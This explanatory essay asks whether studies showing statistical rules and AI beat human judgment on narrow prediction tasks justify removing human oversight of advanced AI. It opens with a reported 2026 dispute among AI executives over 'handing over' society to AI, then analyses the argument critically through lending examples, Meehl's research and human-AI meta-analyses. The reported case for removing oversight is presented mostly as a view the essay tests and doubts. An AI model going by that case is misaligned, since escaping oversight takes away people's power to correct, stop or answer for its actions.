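# Do accuracy findings from narrow prediction tasks justify removing human oversight of advanced AI?

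## The argument from accuracy and the claims it depends on

The argument from accuracy is that people should stop overseeing an AI system when studies find that it does some task more accurately than people do and that people who correct it make its results worse. In this debate, human oversight means any arrangement by which people can check, correct, stop or redirect an AI system, or answer for what it does.

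The argument draws on research that began in 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical formulas. Researchers have usually found the formulas at least as accurate, and newer experiments suggest that a person who can overrule a good algorithm often lowers its accuracy. Those studies mostly concern narrow predictions, such as whether a patient will relapse or a borrower will repay. The systems that some people now propose to trust write software, run research and spend money, and people disagree about how far findings on forecasts apply to them.

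### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the heads of AI companies began to quarrel publicly over the argument. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for the news site Axios on a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that in many cases it should. The reasoning, which Mills attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others, was that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases, prevent disasters or keep people from harming themselves better than any person could, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical.

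The proponents argue that people should drive far less, if at all, when statistics show that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers. The robotaxi company Waymo already reports fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. Crashes are easy to count and nobody wants them, and a driver who takes the wheel back from a safer system endangers other people too. In that setting, preferring human control looks like preferring more injuries. The proponents then extend the argument by analogy to medicine, disaster prevention and eventually much else.

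Amodei had said things that fit this reasoning. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that in a February interview with *The New York Times*, he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also predicted that AI systems would one day lead research projects and give humans orders. But Mills notes that Amodei expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if that led to worse decisions. The reason he gave for fully autonomous weapons, that democracies might need them if their adversaries deployed them first, has little to do with accuracy.

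Amodei answered on 25 November, the day the report appeared, and called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between an AI system that governs a society and one that completes a task. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*). He described his view as mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from end to end. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thought more autonomy for AI "clearly desirable in many cases" of this sort, because it would save lives. It also reports that he would slow or stop some deployments to soften the loss of jobs, and would limit how freely AI systems may build more powerful ones.

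Amodei's case against AI government is meant to hold even if AI would govern well. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, summarizes a post in which he adds that people may want to take part in some activities that AI does better, so as to keep their understanding and control of important affairs.

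Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." His post, which *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes at length, followed an Anthropic employee's announcement that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving* (IANS, 2026) reports that he also objected to "lazy thinking" in the industry, which treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. His objection therefore applies to what companies choose to build, as well as to what people later delegate to AI.

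Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for people losing all "agency and control and voice in the future" is "a terrible sales pitch", The Straits Times reports. Castro observes that Altman's position resembles the one Amodei has stated. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products no different from anyone else's.

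The number of people who hold the argument is hard to establish. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects it welcomes it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites just one writer's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover, and the report from inside Anthropic rests on unnamed sources. Readers of Amodei's reply also disagree about whether he supports a handover. Williams considers this a reasonable inference from his writing, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public and calls the original framing uncharitable. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, raises a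 different objection, that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such systems at all.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "decision", which can refer to very different amounts of control. Mowshowitz points out that people already hand some decisions to AI whenever they let it write code. Williams uses "handoverism" for the belief that an all-powerful AI should have ultimate control over the direction of the human species. The argument from accuracy can seem to apply to both of these cases and to the many cases between them.

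### Predictions, decisions and delegated tasks

Suppose a bank has a model that uses each loan application to predict the chance, from 0 to 1, that the applicant will default, or fail to repay, within two years. The model is a static predictor, which means that it outputs a score or a class for a given case and takes no action itself.

Two years later the bank can look up what happened to each loan. The recorded outcome, 1 for default and 0 for repayment, is called the label or the ground truth. The bank measures the model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the labels. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the average over all loans of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted chance of default and *y* is the label. Lower scores are better. If the model gave a 0.12 chance of default to a borrower who then repaid, its squared error on that loan is 0.0144. A loan officer who gave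 the same borrower a 0.40 chance would have a squared error of 0.16. Averaging these errors over thousands of loans shows who predicts better. Studies also use other measures, such as the share of cases classified correctly, but a claim that a system is "more accurate" than people is normally based on comparing both sets of predictions with labels.

A decision is a choice about what to do, and a prediction alone does not settle it. The bank must also say what it stands to gain and lose. Let *g* be its profit on a loan that the borrower repays and *l* its loss on a default. If the bank cares only about expected profit, it should lend when

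(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *l*, which is the same as *p* < *g* / (*g* + *l*).

If a bank earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default, the cut-off for lending is a one in seven chance of default, or about 14 percent, so an applicant with a 12 percent chance gets the loan. If the bank also counts the hardship a default causes the borrower, and values it at $3,000, the cut-off falls to 10 percent and the bank turns the same applicant away. The decision changes because the bank has changed its judgment about whose losses count and how much, even though the prediction and its accuracy are the same.

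Suppose the owners of a lending business give an AI system a bank account, access to the company's software and a single open-ended instruction to run the business and make it profitable. This system is an AI agent because it chooses and carries out a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. It might decide where to advertise, what applicant data to buy, what interest to charge, how to word a letter to a late payer, when to go to court, and whether to replace the scoring model. Each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one. For example, a lower interest rate attracts different applicants, and a harsh letter may bring in a payment but lose a customer. The owners can see the year's profit in the accounts, but they have no labels giving the right answer for each step.

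Delegation means letting an AI system make and carry out decisions that a person would otherwise make, and its extent varies. A bank that approves every application scored below 14 percent, with no person involved, delegates one repeated decision under a rule that people wrote. The owners of the lending business also delegate writing the rules. Amodei draws a different distinction, between tasks and governance. Running one small lender is plainly a task in his sense, but an agent that set the terms of credit for a whole country would be doing something close to governing, even if its instructions were identical.

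Oversight also takes different forms. In case review, a person can approve or override each decision. The loan officer, for example, sees the application and the model's score, then makes the final decision. In a system audit, people examine samples, totals and rules, and can change or withdraw the system. The bank's auditors might check 500 files every quarter, compare refusals and defaults across neighbourhoods, and then move the cut-off or take the model out of service. Both forms are possible for the agent too. Someone could approve every rate change and letter before it goes out, or the owners could read the agent's logs each month and keep the power to close its bank account.

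### The eight claims

With these terms in place, the argument from accuracy comes apart into eight claims. The lending example shows what each one asserts.

1. The system scores better than people do. On the same applications, the model's predictions come closer to the labels than the loan officers' predictions.
2. People's corrections lower the score. This needs evidence of its own, because a system can beat people and still gain from their help if they catch mistakes that it makes. The bank has to find that the model with officers overruling it does worse than the model alone.
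3. The bank can measure the score fairly. It must be able to tell how the officers' choices and the model's choices would each have turned out, and that includes applicants to whom it never lent.
4. The score tracks what matters. Default within two years is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the result people care about, whether that is the bank's long-run profit or the good that credit does for those who borrow.
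5. The score stays valid once the system acts. The bank calculated it from loans made under its old practices. After the handover, the system's own choices help to determine who applies, on what terms, and who can repay.
6. The tested system resembles the one to be trusted. Results for a scoring model have to hold for an agent that runs the business, or results for this year's agent on small loans have to hold for its successor on mortgages.
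7. Accuracy is all that oversight provides. If people also want oversight so that someone answers for a refusal, or so that they can shut the business down, a gain in accuracy does not by itself show that they can do without it.
8. Case review is the only form of oversight. Claim 2 concerns people who overrule single decisions, whereas the conclusion concerns oversight of every kind, audits and the closing of bank accounts included.

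The argument needs all eight claims to be true, so even very strong evidence for one cannot make up for the failure of another. A perfect scoring record on small loans, for example, would not show that the bank had chosen the right thing to score. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each claim, and who treats the claims as independent, should be only about 43 percent sure that all of them hold (0.9^8). That figure is only an illustration, because the claims are surely not independent. But however they are related, confidence that all of them hold cannot exceed confidence in the least certain claim.

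If a claim on this list fails, it does not follow that oversight should stay, since someone might want to remove it for other reasons, such as cost or speed. A more modest conclusion depends on fewer claims. For example, a bank that only wants to stop its officers overruling the scoring model, and will keep its audits, does not need claim 8. If it has tested that same model on the kind of loans it intends to make, it needs little further evidence for claim 6.

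In the quarrel of November 2026, the three executives objected to claim 7, because they value agency, legitimacy and self-determination for reasons that a record of better decisions does not cancel. None of them based his case on people being more accurate. In Altman's example AI cures cancer, in Wang's it is far more capable than any person, and Amodei allowed that AI may do some things better than the people who would still like to do them. A proponent could concede that oversight provides other things but argue that they are worth less than the lives lost by keeping it. This version is harder to dismiss, since few people would accept many extra road deaths in order to keep driving themselves. It also requires more evidence, because the proponent must now say how large the gain in accuracy is and what people would give up to get it, separately for the car, the bank and the government.

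## Why statistical rules predict better than experts on scored tasks

Seventy years of evidence support the first of the eight claims, that a system scores better than people do, but all of it comes from one kind of comparison, which Meehl defined in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Researchers give an expert the same facts about a person that they enter into a statistical rule, such as age, test scores and past arrests. The expert and the rule each produce a prediction from a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or whether a student will graduate. Once the outcomes are known, researchers check every prediction and see which method was more accurate on average.

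An expert combines the facts mentally, while a statistical rule combines them by steps that a clerk could follow. Meehl compared only these ways of combining facts, which can come from any source, including experts. One early rule, for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock, used 30 items, including psychiatrists' impressions of whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that among patients who failed to improve, the rule was correct for 85 percent and the psychiatrists' forecasts for 49 percent. The psychiatrists probably had an advantage, because the staff who later judged the outcomes may have known their forecasts.

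### Burgess's parolees

The oldest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons. He scored each man on 21 facts, such as his age, offence and earlier convictions, giving one point for each fact in the man's favour. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reproduces the resulting table, which covers 1,000 men. One of the 68 men with 16 points or more broke parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

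Prison psychiatrists had also classed each man as likely to succeed, likely to fail or uncertain. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives figures for two of the psychiatrists and for a version of Burgess's tally that predicts success for anyone with at least ten points.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
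| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists were undecided about a sizable share of the men, whereas the tally gave a prediction for everyone. Grove and Meehl give a somewhat different account, in which three psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than the tally and failure much worse.

The tally is only modestly more accurate than predicting that every man will succeed. In the table that Schuessler reproduces, 285 of the 1,000 men broke parole, so a parole board that expected every man to succeed would have been correct for 715 of them. The tally with its cut-off at ten points was correct for 722. If it predicts failure only for men with six points or fewer, it is correct for 757, which is about 15 percent fewer errors than the board would have made. Later researchers did about as well. Schuessler cites a review of 22 parole tables that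 reduced errors by an average of 16 percent.

Burgess may also have had an advantage over the experts. By Schuessler's account, he gave points for traits whose holders had broken parole less often than average, so he already knew how the men had turned out when he set the points. Grove and Meehl write that he relied on expert opinion to choose the traits. Either way, a rule can beat the experts and still leave most of the uncertainty. Burgess's tally was useful mainly for identifying the few men with very high or very low scores.

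### Later studies and the two meta-analyses

By 1954 Meehl had collected about 20 studies comparing experts with statistical rules, and none holds up as a clear win for the experts. In one, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict first-year grades. The counsellors had interviewed each student and read personality tests, an interest inventory and an eight-page form. The rule used only high school grades and one aptitude test. The counsellors did about as well as the rule for women and worse for men.

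William Grove later led a meta-analysis that pooled 136 studies of outcomes as different as psychiatric diagnoses, parole violations, bankruptcies and football games. His team counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, Grove and Meehl report, 64 studies favoured the rule, 64 were ties and 8 favoured the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which presents the full analysis, puts the average advantage of the rules at about 10 percent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 48 comparisons in 2006 and found similar results, which Recht reports as 52 percent favouring the statistical method, 38 percent ties and 10 percent favouring the experts.

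With so many ties, it is fair to say that rules are at least as accurate as experts, but an overstatement to say they are more accurate. Grove and Meehl think a tie should count for the rule because rules are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. That saving is a good reason to use the formula, but in a tie, accuracy gives a hospital no reason to prefer either one.

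In most of the 136 studies, the experts had the advantage of more information than the rule, and in none did they have less. Professional training and years of experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. The eight studies in which experts predicted better than the rule had no field or profession in common, so Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to the experts' extra information.

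### Why the average score favours a rule

Recht, a computer scientist, argues that the result should surprise nobody, because scoring by averages almost guarantees it. His proof is short. Let *x* stand for everything on record about a person, *y* for the outcome (1 or 0) and *p* for the prediction. A scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*) gives the penalty for each prediction; with the Brier score it is (*p* − *y*)². A forecaster's result is the average penalty over all *N* people:

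average = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*(*p*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Now put people with identical records into the same group. A rule that uses only the record must give everyone in a group the same prediction, *p*(*x*). Let *n*ₓ be the number of people in the group and *q*ₓ the share of them for whom *y* turned out to be 1. Adding up group by group gives

average = Σ (*n*ₓ/*N*) × [*q*ₓ × *S*(*p*(*x*), 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) × *S*(*p*(*x*), 0)]

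Each group's prediction appears only in that group's bracket, so the best prediction is the one that makes that bracket smallest. The bracket otherwise contains only the scoring function and *q*ₓ, the group's outcome rate. For any given scoring function, the best prediction for a group therefore depends only on its members' outcome rate.

Take a group of 100 parolees with identical records, 30 of whom go on to break parole. A forecaster who gives each of them the same probability *p* of doing so gets an average Brier penalty of

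0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*² = (*p* − 0.3)² + 0.21

The penalty is smallest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.3, the group's failure rate. If the score instead counts correct yes-or-no predictions, the best policy is to predict success for all 100 men, which is correct for 70. A psychiatrist who knows that 30 will fail but not which ones, and guesses 30 names, will be correct for only 58 men on average: 9 of the failures and 49 of the successes.

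Nobody knows *q*ₓ in advance, so a statistical rule estimates it from the rate among earlier people with the same record. This works as long as the new people resemble the earlier ones. Recht calls the general phenomenon "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of a metric fixes the best way to act. In his view, agreeing to judge forecasters by averages therefore settles the contest in favor of statistical rules.

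The proof identifies the best forecast only among those that use the record alone, so an expert who knows something more can beat it. Suppose a psychiatrist can correctly divide the 100 men into 50 with a 10 percent risk and 50 with a 50 percent risk. Her average penalty is 0.17, which is better than the rule's 0.21. A rule that had her extra knowledge could match her, but she would still have beaten the one that used only the record. Most of the studies in Grove's meta-analysis gave experts a similar chance to use extra information, but they rarely benefited from it.

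The proof also doesn't show that any rule in actual use comes close to the best one. Twenty-one yes-or-no facts allow more than two million different records, so Burgess could not estimate a rate for each from 3,000 parolees and used a tally as a crude substitute. Researchers had to run the contests to learn that such substitutes usually match or beat trained people, so the finding does not follow from the scoring alone.

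The proof applies only where people accept an average score as the test. Recht himself has doubts about that test. He points out that a doctor or a trial judge may consider benefits that the score omits, and that people affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average. Grove and Meehl had already answered the point about individual cases. They imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver with one bullet and one with five. He would be foolish to ignore the odds just because he will play only once. Their argument is convincing when everyone agrees on which outcome is bad, as in this example. But it does not address the benefits that the score omits. A judge who knows the odds of reoffending must still decide how much a prisoner's family or a victim's wishes should count.

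### How experts lose accuracy

Meehl's successors also wanted to know what the experts were doing wrong. The psychologist Robyn Dawes studied graduate admissions in his own department at the University of Oregon. The faculty had rated 111 of the students from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) tried to predict those ratings from three facts in each student's application: a standard test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college.

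The admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A regression, which fits the weight of each fact to past results, reached 0.38. Dawes got 0.48 by putting the three facts on a common scale and adding them with equal weights. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, and the faculty could not rate rejected applicants. Even the best of the three methods left about three-quarters of the variation in ratings unexplained.

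Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitting takes a lot of data. Dawes estimated that it needs at least 15 or 20 cases per fact, since with fewer the weights pick up chance patterns. Equal weights don't always win, and in Grove's larger collection the fitted formulas did best. But Dawes's result shows that a rule can predict well just by adding up the facts, provided someone has chosen relevant ones and knows whether each raises or lowers the prediction.

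Dawes concluded that people, especially experts, are good at choosing and observing the relevant facts and bad at combining them. His clearest example is Hillel Einhorn's study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded what they saw and then rated how severe each case was overall. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

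Experts predict worse partly because they weight evidence poorly and partly because they apply their weights inconsistently. To separate the two causes, researchers fit a formula to an expert's past judgments and then use its predictions in place of the expert's. The formula keeps the expert's weights but applies them the same way every time. Lewis Goldberg did this with 29 clinicians who used personality test profiles to tell psychosis from neurosis, and by Dawes's count, 26 of the formulas did better than the clinicians they were based on. Grove and Meehl describe the effect as small but note that it had recurred in 15 studies.

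The group of 100 parolees shows how inconsistency worsens a forecaster's score. A psychiatrist's forecasts might average 0.3, the correct figure for the group, even though he gives half the men 0.1 and the other half 0.5 for no good reason. His average penalty would be 0.25, instead of the 0.21 he would get by giving every man 0.3.

Practice does not reliably correct this. Goldberg also told judges the right answer immediately after each judgment, for 861 trials, and they were still far less accurate than a formula that weighted four variables equally.

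### The broken leg

Experts often reply that they notice things a formula leaves out. Meehl raised this point himself, with the example of a sociologist whose formula gives a certain professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If she then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, she should obviously ignore the formula.

Meehl agreed, but he did not think experts could infer much from the case. Anyone can check whether a person is wearing a cast, and everyone knows that a cast limits mobility. A parole board that overrules the table because a prisoner seems remorseful may be wrong both about the remorse and about whether remorse prevents crime.

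Grove and Meehl also argue that when an expert and a rule make the same prediction, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their total scores has to come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would score higher overall, but in the studies they seldom do.

Experts can still be right to depart from a rule in some kinds of cases, as Grove and Meehl recognised. They may depart from it mostly because they weigh the same facts inconsistently, and a few good overrides could go unnoticed among the bad ones. Suppose an expert and a rule disagree about 200 yes-or-no cases, and the expert is right in 90 of them and the rule in 110. Always following the rule would get 20 more cases right than always following the expert. But if 20 of the 200 are true broken-leg cases, and the expert is right in 18 of those, the best policy is to follow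 the expert in the 20 and the rule in the other 180, which gets 126 right.

Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether real disagreements divide this way. They warned that talking experts out of such overrides might lower accuracy, and advised experts to set a high threshold for overruling a formula. Most of their evidence came from experts and formulas predicting separately, so it could not show how well people keep to a high threshold when they can see a formula's answer. Newer experiments that pair people with algorithms test this more directly.

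### When the finding holds

Meehl never proposed to do away with clinicians. Recht explains that Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and machine-readable data, and considered expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Later writers have drawn broader advice from the evidence. Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson cite Grove's tally and conclude that people should leave some decisions entirely to algorithms, in a book quoted at length in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it* (Collins, 2018). For other decisions, they would have people check the algorithm's output for common sense, and they urge companies to track whether human overrides help. A bank can do that for its default forecasts, but the owners of the lending business run by an AI agent can't do it for the agent's separate steps, because they have no labels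 to score those steps against.

A statistical rule also predicts well only if the future resembles the past. Schuessler describes a new parole table that researchers in Illinois drew up in 1938 and others checked against men paroled in 1939 and 1940. At every level of points, fewer men broke parole than the table predicted, by about 13 percent on average. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin's remedy was to correct the table every year using the men who had just finished their first year on parole. Grove and Meehl rightly object that a changing world misleads experts too, but an expert can hear about a new parole law the day it passes, while a table stays the same until somebody revises it.

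How well experts do depends heavily on the task. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, noticed that psychologists who thought poorly of experts had mostly studied judgments about human behaviour, as in clinical psychology, while those who thought highly of them had studied more static fields such as physics. He argued that experts tend to do well when the task is repetitive, when they can break it into parts, when it concerns things rather than people, and when they get feedback.

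Daniel Kahneman, known for research on errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, known for research on skilled professionals such as firefighters, reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and when the expert has had long practice in it with fast, unmistakable feedback. In their conclusions, reproduced by the blogger gaddeswarup (2011), they count medicine and firefighting as fairly regular environments, but consider the future value of individual stocks and long-term political events close to unpredictable. The second condition depends on the first, because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience cannot give accurate feedback about an unpredictable task.

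A loan officer gets poor feedback on her decisions. She waits two years to learn whether a loan was good and never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. A statistical rule has the advantage in work like this because it can combine weak clues from thousands of past cases and apply them the same way each time. When outcomes are close to unpredictable, a rule has little useful information either.

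When the task is regular and feedback comes quickly, experts can match statistical rules. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997), weather forecasters, who learn within days whether they were right, did better than an operational statistical forecasting model and about as well as a regression. Differences between tasks, such as forecasting temperature and forecasting rain, were much greater than differences between forecasters.

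In intensive care, doctors may even predict better than statistical rules. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pools 12 observational studies of predictions made in a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care, and finds that physicians were better than standard scoring systems at telling which patients would die. It compares them by diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a prediction of death among patients who died divided by the same odds among survivors. The physicians' ratio was 1.92 times that of the scoring systems (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08), though both sets of predictions were only moderately accurate. The physicians could presumably see things at the bedside that the scoring systems left out, so they may have done better because they had more information, not because they combined it better.

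## What a person adds to a more accurate algorithm

The argument from accuracy also depends on its second claim, that people's corrections make an algorithm's results less accurate. Most of the studies that Meehl and his successors collected cannot test this claim. More recent experiments can, because a person sees an AI system's answer before giving the final one. When the system is more accurate than the person, the final answers are, on average, less accurate than the system's own. But the person can still know something that the system lacks, and some researchers have found ways to detect and use that knowledge.

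### Experiments with a person, an AI and both together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Each experiment had to measure how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together did a task. The papers also had to be in English and peer-reviewed, with enough detail to compare the three results. Many experiments tested several arrangements or used several measures, so the 106 experiments gave 370 comparisons.

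The researchers used Hedges' *g* to put accuracy, error and quality on one scale. It divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of scores among participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If participants' accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.5 is a loss of about 5 points. The table compares each person-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone.

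| Comparisons | Number | Effect of combining (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People did better with an AI than without one, by 0.64. That figure would matter most to an employer who must keep staff on a task, perhaps for legal reasons, while the loss of 0.23 would matter more to one who is free to hand the whole task to the AI.

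Strictly speaking, neither figure tests the second claim, which compares the pair with the AI alone. Across all 370 comparisons, the pairs did slightly better than the AI alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. But that average includes tasks on which people were better than the AI, and the argument from accuracy is about tasks on which the AI is better. On those tasks, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, which is good evidence for the second claim.

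In an experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. Some participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and others classified pictures of birds, using the same interface and an AI that was 73 percent accurate at either task. On the reviews, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent accurate with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own answer, which would explain the pattern.

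In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the losses are evidence about that one form of case review. Showing people the AI's level of confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

The evidence is also much thinner for creation tasks, in which participants produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, than for decision tasks, in which they choose from a fixed set of options or give a number. Pairs showed no loss on creation tasks, but their apparent gain could be chance because there were just 34 comparisons. Writing software and designing drugs, which Amodei discussed in November 2026, look more like creation tasks than like spotting fake reviews.

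The loss shrank from 0.56 in papers from 2020 and 0.47 in those from 2021 to an average close to zero in 2022 and 2023. Researchers may have learned to design better pairings, or may have chosen different tasks. More recent evidence suggests that the loss persists. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, with almost no overlap in studies, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some of the individual figures may be wrong, but the overall pattern matches what the same team found by hand two years earlier.

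Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include a test of the AI alone. Without that test, a study can show that a person does better with an AI's help, but not whether the AI would have done better still without the person. This gap helps explain why other reviews seem more favourable to teams. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare, published between January 2015 and October 2025, and most reported benefits. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients.

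*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also reports that people improved by 16 to 24 percentage points over working alone when they worked with an AI, even on items that the AI could not solve by itself. In a separate dataset, where the AI only gave advice, people gained nothing from it on the cases that the AI got wrong. A loan officer who receives a score is also only getting advice, and the bank employs her as a reviewer mainly to catch the model's mistakes.

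### Why a less accurate person may know something useful

Good corrections can go unnoticed among bad ones, as with Meehl's broken-leg cases. In the hotel experiment, for every hundred of the AI's answers, people changed four more from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The accuracy figures would be the same whether they made 4 answers wrong and corrected none, or made 14 wrong and corrected 10 because they knew something the AI did not.

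Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test, ExpertTest, that looks for this kind of hidden knowledge. They begin with an outcome *Y* that depends on recorded facts, *X*, and on a hidden factor, *U*, which the expert can observe but nobody has recorded:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + random noise

Suppose a patient's hospital stay exceeds the average by *Y* = *X* + *U* days, with no noise. *X* comes from the patient's chart and is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3. *U* depends on something the patient tells the doctor and is equally likely to be −1 or 1. An algorithm that has only the chart can do no better than forecast *X*. This forecast is always wrong by exactly one day, so its average squared error is 1.

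The doctor has both pieces of information but uses them crudely. She adds a day if the chart is bad and subtracts one if it is good, and does the same for the conversation. When *X* is −1 or 1, her forecast is exactly right. When *X* is −3 or 3, she is wrong by two days, a squared error of 4. Her average squared error is therefore 2, twice the algorithm's. Even the best possible rescaling of her forecasts would reduce it only to 1.5.

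A hospital that looked only at accuracy would drop the doctor, even though her forecast and the chart together give the right answer every time. Anyone who has both can work out *U*. If *X* is 3 and she forecasts an average stay, she must have added a day for the chart and subtracted one for the conversation, so *U* is −1 and the stay will be two days longer than average.

Another doctor might ignore the conversation and use only the chart, in which case his forecasts would add nothing to the algorithm's. The two doctors are hard to tell apart when nobody has written down *U*.

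ExpertTest does this by testing the hypothesis that the expert adds nothing. If that hypothesis is true, then among patients with the same recorded facts, the expert's predictions have no relation to the outcomes. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it as

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

where *Ŷ* is the expert's prediction. If the data contradict this hypothesis, the expert's predictions contain information about the outcome that the recorded facts do not, and no algorithm limited to those facts could fully replace them.

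To run the test, the researchers pair patients whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible. For each pair, a computer decides at random, with even odds, whether to swap the expert's two predictions. It repeats this for the full set of pairs many times, say 1,000, and calculates the total error of the predictions each time. If the expert knows nothing beyond the recorded facts, the real predictions should do about as well as the swapped ones, because it doesn't matter which of two identical-looking patients gets which prediction. If the real predictions beat nearly all the swapped versions, the expert was very probably using information that wasn't recorded.

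Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23. Patients who score 0 or 1 can usually go home safely.

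The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need hospital care. They counted it as correct if the patient later had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. For patients the doctors had sent home, a return and admission within 30 days also counted as needing care. About 42 percent of all patients needed care by this definition. The table compares the doctors' decisions with three rules that each admit everyone above a certain score.

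| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed care | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

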